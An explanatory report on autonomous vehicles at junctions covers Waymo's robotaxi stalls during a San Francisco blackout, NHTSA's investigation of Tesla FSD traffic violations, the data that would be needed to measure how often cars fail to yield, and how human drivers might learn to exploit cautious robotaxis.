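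Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car was recorded as unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or first responders retrieved the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that share. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

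Waymo's total includes stops at dark signals as well as stops caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or a stationary vehicle ahead. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. The true ratio is lower, but the published figures do not show by how much.

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually get through a dark junction. They are weak evidence that the cars followed the all-way-stop rule, because Waymo does not report the order in which vehicles arrived and left. Both a car that took its turn and one that waited until the junction was empty would count as successful crossings. To measure yielding, Waymo would have to count the crossings where another vehicle was waiting and report how often its car went too early, on time or too late.

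An autonomous car that is waiting for a remote worker gives up its turn without making clear to other drivers that they can go, so some of them may keep waiting for it. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety quoted by Fortune (2025), said that such vehicles are generally programmed to stop in uncertain situations. Stopping is a sensible default for one car on a quiet street, but much less so when hundreds of cars do it on the same evening.

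Remote confirmation may not explain every stop. One passenger told The Drive that many people were crossing the street because the lights were out, and he believed the car did not know what to do. A working light interrupts the flow of pedestrians. Without one, a car that waits for a completely clear crosswalk can wait a long time, whereas a human driver might edge forward until somebody lets them through.

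### What Waymo changed

Waymo set up an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Marking the region gives the cars more context, so they need to request confirmation less often.

Bayes' rule shows why this context could help. Suppose one traffic light in 1,000 is normally out of order, and a car's cameras also fail to see one working light in 1,000. When a light looks dark, the chance that it really is dark is only about 50%. If the car knows that 90% of the lights in the area have failed, the chance rises to 99.99%. The priority rule stays the same, but the car becomes more certain that it applies. The numbers are again invented, but they show how a car that is right to hesitate at a dark light on a normal day can be wrong to do so in a blackout.

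SFCTA also reports that at least three of the stopped cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. At a San Francisco city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described further changes, including more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline. It declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has per car. Without the staffing ratio, outsiders cannot work out how large an outage the new system could handle.

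Waymo cars have since been stranded for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of them stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, where some ran out of power. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. Neither the gridlock nor the mayor's request shows that the blackout changes failed, because the traffic lights still had power and human drivers were stuck in the same traffic.

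In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure and that another had tried to pass highway police during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. The right to proceed then depends on what a police officer is doing, which no sign or lane marking shows. The simulators in which drivers learn from lights, stop lines and lane layouts do not test this kind of priority.

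### Tesla and the traffic-law investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the supervision of a driver, who remains responsible for obeying the law. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and estimates that 2.88 million vehicles have the system. The table shows the main kinds of violation. Some reports allege more than one, so the rows overlap.

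| Alleged violation | Drivers' complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Opposing lane or wrong-way road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong lane for going straight or turning | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The red-light cases are the most relevant to right of way. In the six crash reports, a Tesla entered the junction on red, when other traffic had priority, and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Stopping and then going is correct at a stop sign, so in these cases the software may have applied the wrong rule rather than failed to detect the junction.

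Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Cars that share a driving policy can all misread a signal in the same way, whereas a person who misreads one usually makes the mistake alone. The repetition also makes the mistake easier to find and correct.

The investigation provides little information about how FSD yields at junctions without traffic lights. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) defines the alleged defect in terms of red lights, wrong lanes and railway crossings, and does not list failure to yield at a stop or yield sign. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports such a failure in New Jersey, where Tesla's own data confirmed that its driver assistance was engaged during the fatal crash. A single crash is not enough to estimate how common these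 failures are.

To estimate how common a violation is, a researcher needs to know the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities to commit it. If cars had driven 100 million miles with FSD engaged, six red-light crashes would amount to one every 17 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, they would amount to one every 830 million. The number of vehicles is not an adequate substitute for exposure. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a file opened in October 2026 on a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, lists four incidents and about 1,000 vehicles. That is about 200 times the rate per vehicle in the FSD investigation, but the comparison is meaningless because the violations are different, a robotaxi may drive all day, and many owners may hardly use FSD.

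NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of miles driven each month with FSD engaged. It extended the deadline for that answer to 23 February 2026 (NHTSA, 2026) and, in a later memo, extended the deadline for Tesla's account of each crash to 17 April (NHTSA, 2026). In June, a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and described dangerous gaps in the regulator's data on autonomous vehicles.

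Mileage would still be a rough measure, because a motorway journey involves hardly any junctions. For signal violations, the number of red lights approached would be better. For yielding, the best measure is the number of meetings in which two vehicles would have reached the same space at the same time if neither had yielded. De Ceunynck and colleagues counted such meetings by hand in Belgium, and a car that records its surroundings could do so automatically. Researchers would also have to count the times a supervising driver braked before FSD could break the rule, because an attentive driver would otherwise make the software look better than it is.

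### Driving style as a company's choice

Companies also choose how assertively their cars drive. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive, partly because very passive cars were disrupting traffic. Tesla software released that autumn let owners choose among driving profiles ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Cars drive faster and change lanes more often in the more assertive profiles.

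These are, in effect, driver types. A Tesla owner chooses one for a single car, much as a researcher sets the parameters of a simulated driver. Waymo can change its whole fleet at once, so the mix of types on a real road can shift overnight, which does not happen in a human population.

At an all-way stop, "assertive" can describe a car that goes promptly when its turn comes or one that goes before its turn. The first uses its own priority, which helps everyone because the others know what to expect, while the second takes someone else's. Reports that a fleet has become more assertive do not distinguish between the two, and neither do settings for speed and lane changes. NHTSA's list of details that Tesla must supply for each incident includes the software version, but not the profile the owner had selected.

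The junction game gives a company a reason to make its cars somewhat assertive. Other drivers have an incentive to pull out in front of a car they know will always stop, but if the car insists on its priority even occasionally, waiting can become their better choice. A real company cannot let its cars hit people to enforce priority, but it can make them hold their speed for longer and brake later, provided they can still stop in time.

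### Do people push in front of autonomous cars?

This reasoning assumes that people notice how autonomous cars behave and take advantage of it. There is little field evidence on whether they do. The pedestrians in Soni and Fox's study faced a vehicle too slow to be much of a threat, and the lane changes analysed by Chung and colleagues are weak evidence against the assumption.

A convincing study would observe the same junctions over many months. Researchers would record every gap in front of a main-road car that a waiting side-road driver could have taken, along with the car's speed and whether it was visibly autonomous. If side-road drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of autonomous cars, that would suggest they expected those cars to brake. If the difference also grew from month to month, they would probably have learned this from experience.

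Counting only the drivers who pull out, and not the gaps drivers refuse, could easily mislead. Suppose 30 drivers pull out in front of autonomous cars and 20 in front of human-driven ones. If the autonomous cars left 300 usable gaps and the human-driven cars left 100, drivers took 10% of the gaps in front of autonomous cars and 20% of those in front of human-driven cars, so the higher count is not evidence of exploitation. Autonomous cars that keep a long distance from the vehicle ahead will leave more gaps.

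Some drivers who would be ashamed to cut in front of another person may see nothing wrong with cutting in front of an empty robotaxi. If so, the norm protects people rather than vehicles. The researchers would have to ask drivers about their reasons, because drivers could also cut in simply because they expect the robotaxi to stop.

### Human drivers who never change

Most simulations of mixed traffic cannot represent any of this learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) notes that popular simulators, including SUMO, Vissim and CARLA, usually control the surrounding vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded vehicle movements. IDM and MOBIL capture important features of traffic as a whole, but they do not reproduce well how individual drivers vary and adapt.

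A simulated driver that follows the IDM brakes when the car ahead slows down, but it cannot learn from repeated encounters that robotaxis always give way. Models that imitate recorded people have a similar limitation, because they reproduce the habits people had when the recordings were made. If autonomous cars were rare then, the recordings contain few habits that people formed by encountering them.

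The study by Chung and colleagues is a partial exception because its human drivers could copy more successful neighbours, but they could not learn to treat autonomous cars differently from human-driven ones.

In the junction game, the predicted effect of adding autonomous cars depends on what the side-road drivers can learn. Suppose that autonomous cars on the main road always let side-road drivers out and that human drivers there never do. If the side-road drivers follow a fixed rule of waiting, adding autonomous cars does not change their behaviour. If they learn but cannot tell the cars apart, they keep waiting until autonomous cars make up about 79% of main-road traffic, and then begin to go. If they can recognise autonomous cars, they learn to pull out in front of them almost from the start.

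Side-road drivers who push in front of autonomous cars might start doing the same to human drivers. If enough of them did, the main road would lose its priority even where no autonomous car was present. The game's thresholds are not predictions for real roads, but a simulation in which human drivers' behaviour is fixed cannot show such a change.

Learning could also strengthen the legal right of way. At the unsigned junction in Belgium, drivers on the busier road had apparently stopped expecting anyone from the side. Autonomous cars that took their legal priority carefully but reliably at such a junction would give these drivers a reason to check for side traffic again.

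The companies adapt too, so a forecast has to include both sides. A company might release cautious cars, find that people push in, and then update them to be bolder. Drivers who had learned that these cars always stop would keep expecting it until they learned otherwise, and that period could be more dangerous than either the cautious stage or the bold one. As with the stubborn cars in Silk, timing could matter. An update might have more influence in the first year of a robotaxi service, while habits are still forming, than in the fifth.
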